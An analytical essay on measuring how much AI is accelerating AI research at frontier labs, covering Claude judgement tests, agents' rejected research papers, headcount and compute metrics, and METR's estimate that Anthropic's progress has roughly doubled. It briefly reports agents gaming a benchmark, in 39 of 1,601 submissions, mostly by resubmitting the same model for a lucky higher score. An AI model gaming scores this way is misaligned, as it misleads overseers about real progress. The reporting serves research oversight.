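In most research, no score appears after each decision. Anthropic tried to test Claude's judgement in this situation with records of real sessions from January to March 2026, in which researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to each of these points, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposed step was better than the one the researcher had taken.

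Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, the margin of sampling error on each figure is eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% does not mean that Claude usually has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Claude would win more than half of all research decisions only if researchers had gone wrong in over two-thirds of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the 64% among the best evidence for acceleration and describes it as Claude beating humans, which overstates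 the result.

The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried Claude's. Untested suggestions can look better than they are. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. After experts carried out both sets of ideas, the AI ideas lost that advantage and reviewers preferred the human projects. A better test of Claude would carry out both next steps from the same starting point, though this would require more resources.

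The comparison is more useful for tracking change, because it tested every model on the same moments. It suggests Claude is getting better at noticing when an investigation is going wrong. It does not show whether researchers let Claude make such decisions, which is a separate question about control.

### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could combine all these skills. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. It tests open-ended work on a question whose answer the agent cannot look up, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

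Ordinary peer review would have been a less reliable test. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the ones that got in.

The two questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for running experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. The only human help with the engineering was the basic setup and a repair to the software running the agents. But the original researchers gave the agents' papers 2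 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had started well, with hypotheses similar to the researchers' own early ideas, but they gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but committed to the first after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data, and when they failed, it set out to argue that no method of that kind could work, which its grader called a huge leap.

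The problem persisted despite feedback. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither went back to try a fundamentally different approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

One objection is that the comparison was unfair, because the original researchers had months and nobody tested what a person could do in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused, and that the graders mainly criticised the choice of experiments and data, not the number of experiments. They also repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, but again ran inadequate experiments and made no original contribution.

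Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Stronger models have since appeared, so the rejections are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. The finding that the agents succeeded at engineering but failed at judgement is more convincing, because both results came from the same agents on the same projects. It also surprised the team's collaborators, as nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors.

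These experiments tested AI alone, but labs mostly use it in teams of people. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) reports a November pilot in which a team of people used AI. It suggests, as a hypothesis for further study, that private conversations with AI may make it harder for colleagues to evaluate results together. An AI system also produced a draft paper without human help. The draft's quality was not compared with that of the team's work, so even this pilot did not compare AI, people and both together on a whole project.

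### Why a clear score helps so much

An agent that usually fails can still produce a good result if it makes many attempts and a reliable score identifies the successful ones. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one success. Suppose the score is replaced by a reviewer who accepts every good result but also 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, about five good results and nine or ten bad ones will pass. A result that passes then has only about a one-in-three chance of being good, and making 1,000 attempts would not improve those odds.

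This helps explain why agents did so well on training code and on Chen and colleagues' benchmarks but failed to write a publishable paper. Scores can also be used to train AI. Kirgis and colleagues note that if AI could reliably judge the quality of research, developers could use those judgements to train better AI researchers. Without reliable judgements, progress on open-ended research may be slower.

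Experiments tend to use tasks with clear scores because they are the easiest to test, and this choice accounts for some of AI's apparent strength. METR rates the tasks in its benchmark on 16 kinds of messiness found in real work. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than eight. Longer and messier tasks are also expensive to give to people. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that paying one programmer to do a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

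Even a well-designed experiment may give the wrong answer when the work depends on judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-written safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. If the graders in a three-way comparison missed such errors, AI alone could appear to beat the mixed teams because its mistakes were harder to spot. A success on such work therefore needs more checking than a faster piece of code, which anyone can run and time.

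AI may get better at judgement, but labs do not have to wait until it does. Much of the work of building models already has a score, such as training speed or benchmark performance, and agents can speed up that part now. How far frontier labs rely on open-ended research, as opposed to improving well-defined measures, is something Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell. If most of the labs' work is improving such measures, the two rejected papers matter less for the pace of progress than Chen and colleagues' results.

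Someone still has to check that a higher score means a better model. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents submitted. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

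## Headcount, hiring, compute and spending

If AI does more of a company's research, its payroll and computing bills should eventually reflect that. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the number of researchers by team and seniority, the share of computing power used for each research activity, and the capital share, which is the percentage of AI research spending that goes to compute. Companies already keep most of these records, so the measures cost less than experiments and depend less on opinion. But AI can replace researchers or make them more valuable, and the records may look similar in both cases.

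| Measure | If AI replaces researchers | If AI makes researchers more valuable | Other causes of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Falls | Stays high or rises | Funding, the job market, new priorities |
| Division of compute | More goes to the company's own agents | More goes to agents and experiments | Customer demand, more efficient models |
| Capital share | Rises | Rises or falls, depending on whether compute or pay grows faster | Larger training runs, chip prices |

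### Researchers by team and seniority

Chan and colleagues would count the people who build models, but not those who build products on top of them or business, marketing and legal staff. They want separate figures for each team because a total would not show people moving between teams. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, partly through hiring and partly because existing researchers moved into that work. Growth sped up after a security incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face, so the increase had a cause other than automation.

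Total headcount can also hide a halt in junior hiring. Suppose a lab has 400 junior and 100 senior researchers. Over a year it promotes 50 juniors, hires nobody and loses nobody. It still has 500 researchers, and the halt shows up only in the breakdown by seniority, which is now 350 junior and 150 senior.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how much performance varies among researchers, since powerful tools may help some people much more than others. They suggest proxies for performance such as salaries, compute budgets, completed objectives and the number of code commits. All of these are weak proxies in research, where a breakthrough can follow a long period with little visible output.

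### Posts that never open

A company can replace researchers with AI without dismissing anyone. Hiring substitution occurs when a company does not create or refill a post because AI does the work. This cause is hard to establish, since a lab may also leave posts empty because it is short of money, has decided to buy chips instead, or has failed to find good candidates.

Vacancy records show whether the lab is choosing to hire fewer people or failing to fill open posts. Junior hiring figures show whether the missing posts are at the level of work that agents now do. Output per team matters because a smaller team that produces less has probably dropped some of its work rather than handed it to AI. The lab also needs to estimate how many people it would have hired without AI.

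Comparing teams whose work AI does well with teams whose work it does less well could help estimate how much AI has reduced hiring. OpenAI's agents, for instance, are far more reliable at checking training runs than at writing inference code. Suppose the teams that monitor training and the teams that write inference code each used to open 20 junior posts a year. Now the monitoring teams open 8 and the inference teams open 16. If the four posts lost from inference reflect company-wide causes, AI may account for about eight of the twelve lost from monitoring. This estimate is too low if agents also replaced some hires on the inference teams, and too high if the company had another reason to shrink monitoring.

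The lab might spend the eight salaries it saved on people who design experiments. AI can therefore replace hires on one team while the lab's total research staff grows.

A large rise in output per person also does not imply an equal number of lost jobs. The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, but most such companies would never have employed 10,000 people.

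OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 101 respondents.

Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents do as much as ten without them, an uplift of about 1.67. Under Greenblatt's formula, which combines labour and compute, the two answers agree if the exponent on labour is about 0.41, which is within the range he finds plausible. Agents would then make research about 1.23 times as fast. That is much smaller than the productivity gains Anthropic's staff report, perhaps because people answer more cautiously when they have to say what they would give up. But respondents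 were imagining a three-month trade, and losing 40% of a team could do damage that takes longer to appear. The survey also doesn't show that OpenAI has hired fewer people.

The best-known evidence from the wider labour market is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25. It found a 13% relative decline in their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Sceptics point to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, which hit many of the same jobs. The study adjusts for shocks to individual firms, but this would not remove a shock that fell mainly on junior programmers. The finding is consistent with AI replacing some hiring across the economy, but it is weak evidence about frontier labs, which employ a small and unusual group of people and have much faster-growing budgets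 than most firms.

### Why headcount can rise until late in automation

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models how a lab could automate most of its research and still want more researchers. He treats research as a large set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. In the model, a lab divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress.

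Progress depends on an average of how much of each task gets done, and the parameter θ determines the type of average. If θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, so doing a lot of one task makes up for doing little of another. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which the weakest tasks pull down sharply. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and to Amdahl's law. Jones cites earlier estimates of θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median of about −1. Those estimates come from variation in the people on research teams, so they may not hold for machines.

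Let γ be the share of tasks that machines do, and *C* the amount of work a dollar buys from a machine divided by what it buys from a person. With θ at −1,

capital share = 1 / (1 + √*C* × (1 − γ)/γ).

A lab uses machines only where they are at least as cost-effective as people, so *C* is at least 1 and the capital share can't exceed γ. Automating more tasks raises the capital share, but improving machines at tasks they already do lowers it. With better machines, the lab needs less money for those tasks and can spend more on the people who do the rest.

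The table applies the formula to a lab that starts with 1,000 researchers and keeps its budget and wages constant.

| Tasks machines do | Work per dollar, machines relative to people | Capital share | Researchers | Rate of progress |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4 times | 33% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 50% | 100 times | 9% | 1,364 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 100 times | 47% | 789 | 15.6 |
| 99% | 100 times | 91% | 138 | 47 |

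The first row uses a capital share of about a third, which Jones takes as typical of research in general. When machines improve from 4 to 100 times as cost-effective, the lab hires 364 more people, even though no tasks move from machines back to people. The rate of progress nearly doubles. Even infinitely productive machines would make it only 2.25 times as fast while people still do half the tasks.

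Automating 90% of the tasks makes progress more than 15 times as fast, but the lab still employs 79% of its original number of researchers. If its budget had doubled in the meantime, it would employ 1,579 researchers. Headcount falls steeply between 90% and 99% automation. A lab's headcount could therefore look reassuringly stable through most of the acceleration.

Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, drawing on *O-Ring Automation*, a 2026 paper by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could stay high or rise as long as research depends on something only people do, such as setting its direction. A growing research staff is therefore poor evidence that full automation is far away.

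Jones's model takes wages as given, but frontier labs compete for the same few people, so some of the money might go into higher pay instead of more posts. The model also assumes that people are equally productive at every task, but a junior programmer whose work agents take over may not be able to choose research directions. Junior posts could therefore disappear well before total headcount falls, which is another reason to count them separately.

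### How capital share can rise without automation

Chan and colleagues calculate capital share by dividing the cost of compute for research by total research spending, including pay and other costs. Suppose a lab's yearly spending on compute rises from $6 billion to $24 billion, mostly because of larger training runs, while its spending on pay rises from $2 billion to $3 billion. Ignoring other costs, its capital share rises from 75% to 89%, even though it hasn't automated any research tasks.

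Real automation could have a much smaller effect on the capital share. Suppose agents now take over enough work for the lab to cut its pay bill from $3 billion to $2.5 billion, but it spends an extra $100 million on compute. The capital share rises from 89% to 91%. Someone who saw only the percentages would probably think the larger training runs were the more important change.

Falling chip prices can also lower the capital share. If prices halved, the lab could buy its original $6 billion of compute for $3 billion, and its capital share would drop from 75% to 60%, even though people would be doing no more of the work.

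In Jones's model, a capital share of 89% means that machines do at least 89% of the tasks. Those tasks include the arithmetic of training a model, which people never did by hand, so a lab with that share could still have plenty of work for people. Jones's machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, and he warns that better AI improves only some of them. In an AI lab, capital share combines the chips that train models, which are closer to particle accelerators, with chips of the same kind that run coding agents, which are closer to researchers.

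The model also suggests why the division matters. If all of a lab's machines become 1% more productive, research speeds up by 1% multiplied by the capital share, or 0.75% if the share is 75%. If agents make up only 5% of the machines by cost, making only the agents 1% more productive speeds up research by less than 0.04%. Agents would speed up research much more by taking over tasks from people, but capital share can't show whether they have.

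Chan and colleagues suggest reading capital share alongside the division of compute, to separate spending on training from spending on agents. They also mention a broader version of capital share that accounts for human labour anywhere in the supply chain. For instance, part of what a lab pays for chips goes to the engineers who design them, so even a lab with a capital share of 100% could depend heavily on human work.

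Company accounts may eventually provide some of the data. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic has filed an S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the American public. To calculate capital share, an analyst needs accounts that separate research compute from the compute that serves customers, and researchers' pay from other pay.

### Where the compute goes

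Chan and colleagues would break down a company's compute use into evaluation, experiments, several stages of training, the company's own use of AI, and its customers' use. They are most interested in the company's own use relative to its customers' use. If both double, the company may simply be growing, but if its own use quadruples while its customers' use doubles, its staff are probably relying more on AI.

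Efficiency complicates the comparison, because agents that do twice as much work with half as much compute per task use the same total compute. Customer demand does too, because a successful product can reduce the agents' share of compute without changing how researchers work.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could collect the figures, though their main aim is to verify an agreed slowdown in AI development. The company would log every job on its chips, including the hours used, chip type, user, model and data. It would then adjust for differences between chips and separate capabilities research from other work. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is too easy to cheat, but that further checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade them.

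Outside estimates are much coarser. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cited an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference, which left about half for training and experiments. A single figure for inference doesn't distinguish the compute used to answer customers from the compute used to run researchers' agents.

Anthropic published a narrower breakdown in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work accounted for about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research in a sample week, 13 to 20 July, according to Mint. Its share was about 12% within AI-driven research.

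The 12% is safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, not AI-driven research's share of Anthropic's compute. The two percentages don't give that second share, but they imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of the research compute. If it had used more, 12% of it would exceed the 6% that all safety work received. If it used 20%, safety's share of the remaining research compute would be 4.5%.

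Safety's larger share of AI-driven research doesn't show that AI helps safety researchers more. Capabilities research may use more of its compute on large training runs that people direct, which would lower safety's share of the research that AI doesn't drive. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative because it classified work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. Anthropic also cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, according to Business Today. One week is a small sample, since a single large training run could change the percentages considerably.

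More detailed figures would be commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. They suggest that companies report their capital share and division of compute to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals.

### What an agent count leaves out

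Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The count excludes agents on its other platforms and doesn't separate research from engineering. It also doesn't account for how hard the agents' tasks were or whether they succeeded.

Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents that month. If these were the same 30,000 agents and they ran continuously, each made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. But a decision could be as minor as opening a file, so this rate is weak evidence of how much research they completed.

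The number of agents running at once can fall when agents improve. Suppose staff start 1,000 tasks an hour and each takes an agent two hours. On average, 2,000 agents are running at once. If a new model finishes each task in one hour, the average falls to 1,000, though the agents complete just as much work. The number can also rise without any gain in output, for instance if several agents duplicate one another's work.

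Measuring agents' working time relative to the number of researchers avoids some of these problems, though it still gives a slow agent more credit than a fast one for the same work. OpenAI's agents now work 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

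OpenAI also values each researcher's agent use at the list prices it charges outside developers. The August figures come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers*, and the September figures come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day | Ratio |
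|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 | About 12 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | About 7 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | About 10 |

The heaviest users pulled further ahead from September to October, as OpenAI says, but the ratio was even higher in mid-August. These figures therefore don't show the steady widening that Chan and colleagues would look for. Heavy spending is also a doubtful sign of good performance, since an agent that makes no progress still costs money.

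At $2,400 a day, the median researcher's agents would cost $600,000 over 250 working days at list price, as much as a researcher paid that amount. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, because list prices normally include a profit. Spending on agents per dollar of researchers' pay would be more informative than capital share, because a larger training run would not change it. The ratio would rise whether OpenAI replaced researchers with agents or kept them all and gave each one more agents, so readers would also need figures for headcount and junior intake to tell which had happened.

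Running more agents also leaves fewer chips for experiments. Free Press Journal reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but that the company cautions that compute supply may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run. A lab short of chips could then get more research done by running fewer agents, and its agent count would fall even though people had not taken back any important work.

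## Working back from the pace of progress

Lines of code, ratings, hours and budgets all describe the work of building models. An evaluator can also work backwards from the finished models. The evaluator measures the capability of successive models, checks whether it has grown faster recently than in an earlier period, and rules out other causes of any speedup. AI's help probably explains whatever speedup remains.

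The remainder attributed to AI is very sensitive to mistakes in the earlier steps. Suppose a lab's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20. Larger training runs explain 4 of the extra points and a new source of data explains 1, which leaves 5 for AI. If the models really gained only 17 points, AI's share would be 2, so a three-point measurement error more than doubles AI's apparent contribution. The remainder also includes the effects of any causes that nobody thought of.

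### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models soon get nearly everything right and their scores stop rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the institute that also proposed the Automation Levels, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark, so that the predicted score is

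score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score 73%, and further gains of 10 points should raise the score to 88% and then 95%. Capability rises by the same amount each time, but the score rises by 23 percentage points, then 15, then 7. As scores on easier benchmarks approach the maximum, harder benchmarks can replace them, because enough models have taken both to place them on the same scale.

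The points have no natural unit. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, which is meaningful only if a point near the top of the scale represents about as much progress as a point lower down. Nobody can check that directly. Someone who stretched the top of the scale could make progress across the same models appear to accelerate.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes models the company has not released. A public index includes a model only after its release, so it can miss months of recent progress.

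Chan and colleagues' fifth metric measures the pace by how much less compute a lab needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If the requirement used to fall to a third every year and now falls to a ninth, this kind of progress has doubled in speed, because a fall to a ninth used to take two years. Larger training runs can't inflate the figure, because it counts only savings at constant performance. It doesn't distinguish savings found by people from those found by AI. It is also expensive to measure for the largest models, where a technique that worked on small ones may fail.

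### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the fullest attempt at this inference on 5 November 2026. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the effort equalled about two and a half people working full time. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

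According to its summary, which thezvi reproduces, METR saw nearly every kind of measure proposed for automation: benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, code and pull requests, and staff surveys by team. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

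The central published result is METR's finding that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The data include three models that Anthropic had not released, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae notes that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes these models.

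METR's overall judgement, based on the index and confidential evidence, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Accounts of the report give several uncertainty ranges, which describe different things.

| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate from AECI scores |
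| 1.1 to 2.9 times | AECI estimates under other choices of method |
| 1.3 to 3 times | METR's judgement after weighing all its evidence |

Lorica (2026) gives the second range in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. thezvi calls the third a confidence interval, but METR says only that it "would not be surprised" if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3, and attaches no probability to the range. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every variant of the analysis gave a figure of about two, so the low end of the second range looks like an outlier.

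*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged the speed-up to be about two. Forecasters outside METR had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula links researchers' productivity to progress, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong.

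### Other explanations for the faster pace

Training compute is the obvious alternative explanation for the faster progress, but METR is confident that it isn't the cause. As thezvi quotes the claim, Anthropic's training runs did get larger, but they grew no faster than before, so their growth should have produced progress only at the old rate.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that compute can increase in jumps. A lab might gain 8 points a year from better methods and another 4 all at once every two years, when it trains a much larger model. It would average 10 points a year, but gain 12 in a year with a larger model and 8 in a year without one. Comparing those two years would suggest a 1.5-fold acceleration even though the long-run pace hadn't changed. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and Ord calculates that allowing for a one-off jump reduces the acceleration to about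 1.4, according to Rodriguez.

The later models give some reason to doubt Ord's explanation. After a single jump, new models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, so adding them to the data should lower the estimate. Instead, adding Anthropic's newest models raised it from 1.7 to 1.9. Ord could still be right if those models also came from unusually large runs. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues instead that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part it could publish.

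The result also weakened when METR included models from all developers, with the acceleration falling to 1.4. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 7 points a year while the best models from any company gained 10, and Anthropic's now gain 14. Anthropic would have doubled its own pace, but it would be improving only 1.4 times as fast as the leaders used to. Some of its acceleration would then come from catching up with rivals, perhaps by using methods they already had.

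Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In the second case, competitors' scores would exaggerate what their models can do and so would be a misleading standard. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the question with public data, expecting to undermine METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that it convinced him.

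Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have raised the pace. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, METR reasons that such causes may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long.

The published evidence that AI caused the acceleration is mostly testimony and timing. Researchers told METR that Claude had greatly sped up their areas. One said the team found promising directions because people could try ten ideas with Claude and see which worked. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. The timing is weak evidence, since anything else that changed at Anthropic in October 2025 fits it equally well. The interviews are stronger evidence because they describe how AI could have had this effect, although people who use a tool all day are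 not neutral judges of it.

Two weaknesses would remain even if METR had identified every cause correctly. First, the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work, as METR warned, according to Infobae. A model could get much better at coding problems with a known answer and only slightly better at running a long project. Second, the baseline is Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, and if that was unusually slow, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration.

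The index can also understate progress. METR notes that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems, according to Rodriguez. Further automation could also raise the pace above what a year of scores shows. These points add uncertainty to the true figure in both directions and are a good reason to treat "about two" as a rough estimate for one kind of task.

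### What 80% of the acceleration means

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This figure is a share of the acceleration, not the share of Anthropic's research that AI does.

If the old pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, the acceleration is 1. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2, so without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one. The split can also be multiplicative, in which case AI multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the other causes multiplied it by 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

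| | Split by addition | Split by multiplication |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pace without AI, relative to the old pace | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Factor by which AI raises the pace | 1.67 | 1.74 |

METR describes the 80% as a share of the acceleration, which most naturally means a share of the added pace, so the first column is the better reading. Using the index's 1.9 instead of 2 would lower the pace without AI only slightly, to 1.18. The guess of 80% matters more. If the right figure were 60%, the pace without AI would have been 1.4, and AI would have raised it by a factor of only 1.43.

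On the additive reading, the added 0.8 is 40% of the present pace of 2, but that is still not AI's share of the work. For example, people in a lab might lose half of every week waiting for someone to restart crashed training runs, although the restarts take only 5% of staff hours. If an agent took over the restarts and did them instantly, the lab's pace would double, and AI would have caused all of the acceleration by doing 5% of the work.

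At a second lab, AI did 95% of the work both last year and this year. The lab has just doubled its pace because it bought a better dataset, so AI caused none of the acceleration despite doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic could be like either lab or neither. The 80% figure is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work, or 10%, or 60%. It also excludes any help AI was already giving between March 2024 and October 2025, because that help is part of the old pace. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with early signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

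### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by considerably more. Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR, but the calculation is her own, and she did not take part in the investigation or see the confidential version.

A model's capability depends on its training compute and on improvements in method, which Anthropic has sometimes called compute multipliers because each one has the same effect as training with more compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra progress has to come from the multipliers. To double the overall pace of progress, they would have to grow 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds of past progress, or three times as fast if they supplied half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow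 for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

Like Greenblatt, she then allows for the compute that researchers need to test their ideas. She gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in finding multipliers. This gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9, a range that includes Greenblatt's figure of 5.3.

Cotra goes further than Greenblatt, arguing that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each later improvement takes more work to find. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, which was enough to offset this only at the old pace of research, so AI's uplift has to keep rising to sustain the new pace. Cotra thinks the required uplift may be about 10 after some months of faster progress, though she is very uncertain.

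Her last step could reconcile the twelvefold gain that staff reported in October with only a doubling of the pace. Both figures could be right if good ideas have become harder to find. But she doesn't estimate the size of this effect from data, and staff may instead have exaggerated the gain.

The same step matters for predicting whether the pace will keep rising. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of the feedback between better models and faster research reaches superintelligence within a year. But easy ideas are running out, so an uplift that stayed at 10 would gradually produce less progress. The pace rises only if each generation of models increases the uplift faster than ideas get harder to find. METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this assessment, and its understanding of these bottlenecks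 changed several times during the project.

### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks and, as Cotra points out, its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

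Anthropic gives a safety reason for the redactions as well as commercial secrecy. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish argues that showing exactly what drives the speed-up could give rivals a roadmap and so worsen the dangers that concern METR. He believes the company made the right decision but is still weighing it.

The argument is reasonable for details of training methods but less convincing for totals. A rival who learned how many times faster algorithmic efficiency improves now than in 2024 would know that large gains exist, which METR's headline already shows, but not how to get them. Anthropic might answer that the split between stages of training could show a rival where to look.

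METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so the public knows how much it is taking on trust. The first two steps of the inference, measurement and comparison, rest partly on published numbers that outsiders such as Ord and Tadepalli can dispute, but readers must mostly trust METR on the last two. Even the people who saw all the evidence disagree about how to interpret it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain how to combine it.

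### Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace

Anthropic's safety policy relies on this uncertain number. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, the company reaches its threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the doubling is plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. An older version, which Chan and colleagues quote, compared progress with that of 2018 to 2024. According to Rodriguez, by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development.

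Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether she is right depends on three details of the wording.

The policy compares the present pace with the fastest sustained earlier pace, whereas METR compares it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic was unusually slow in those months, twice that pace may be less than twice its fastest sustained pace. The weakness in METR's baseline therefore matters more for the threshold than for the general finding.

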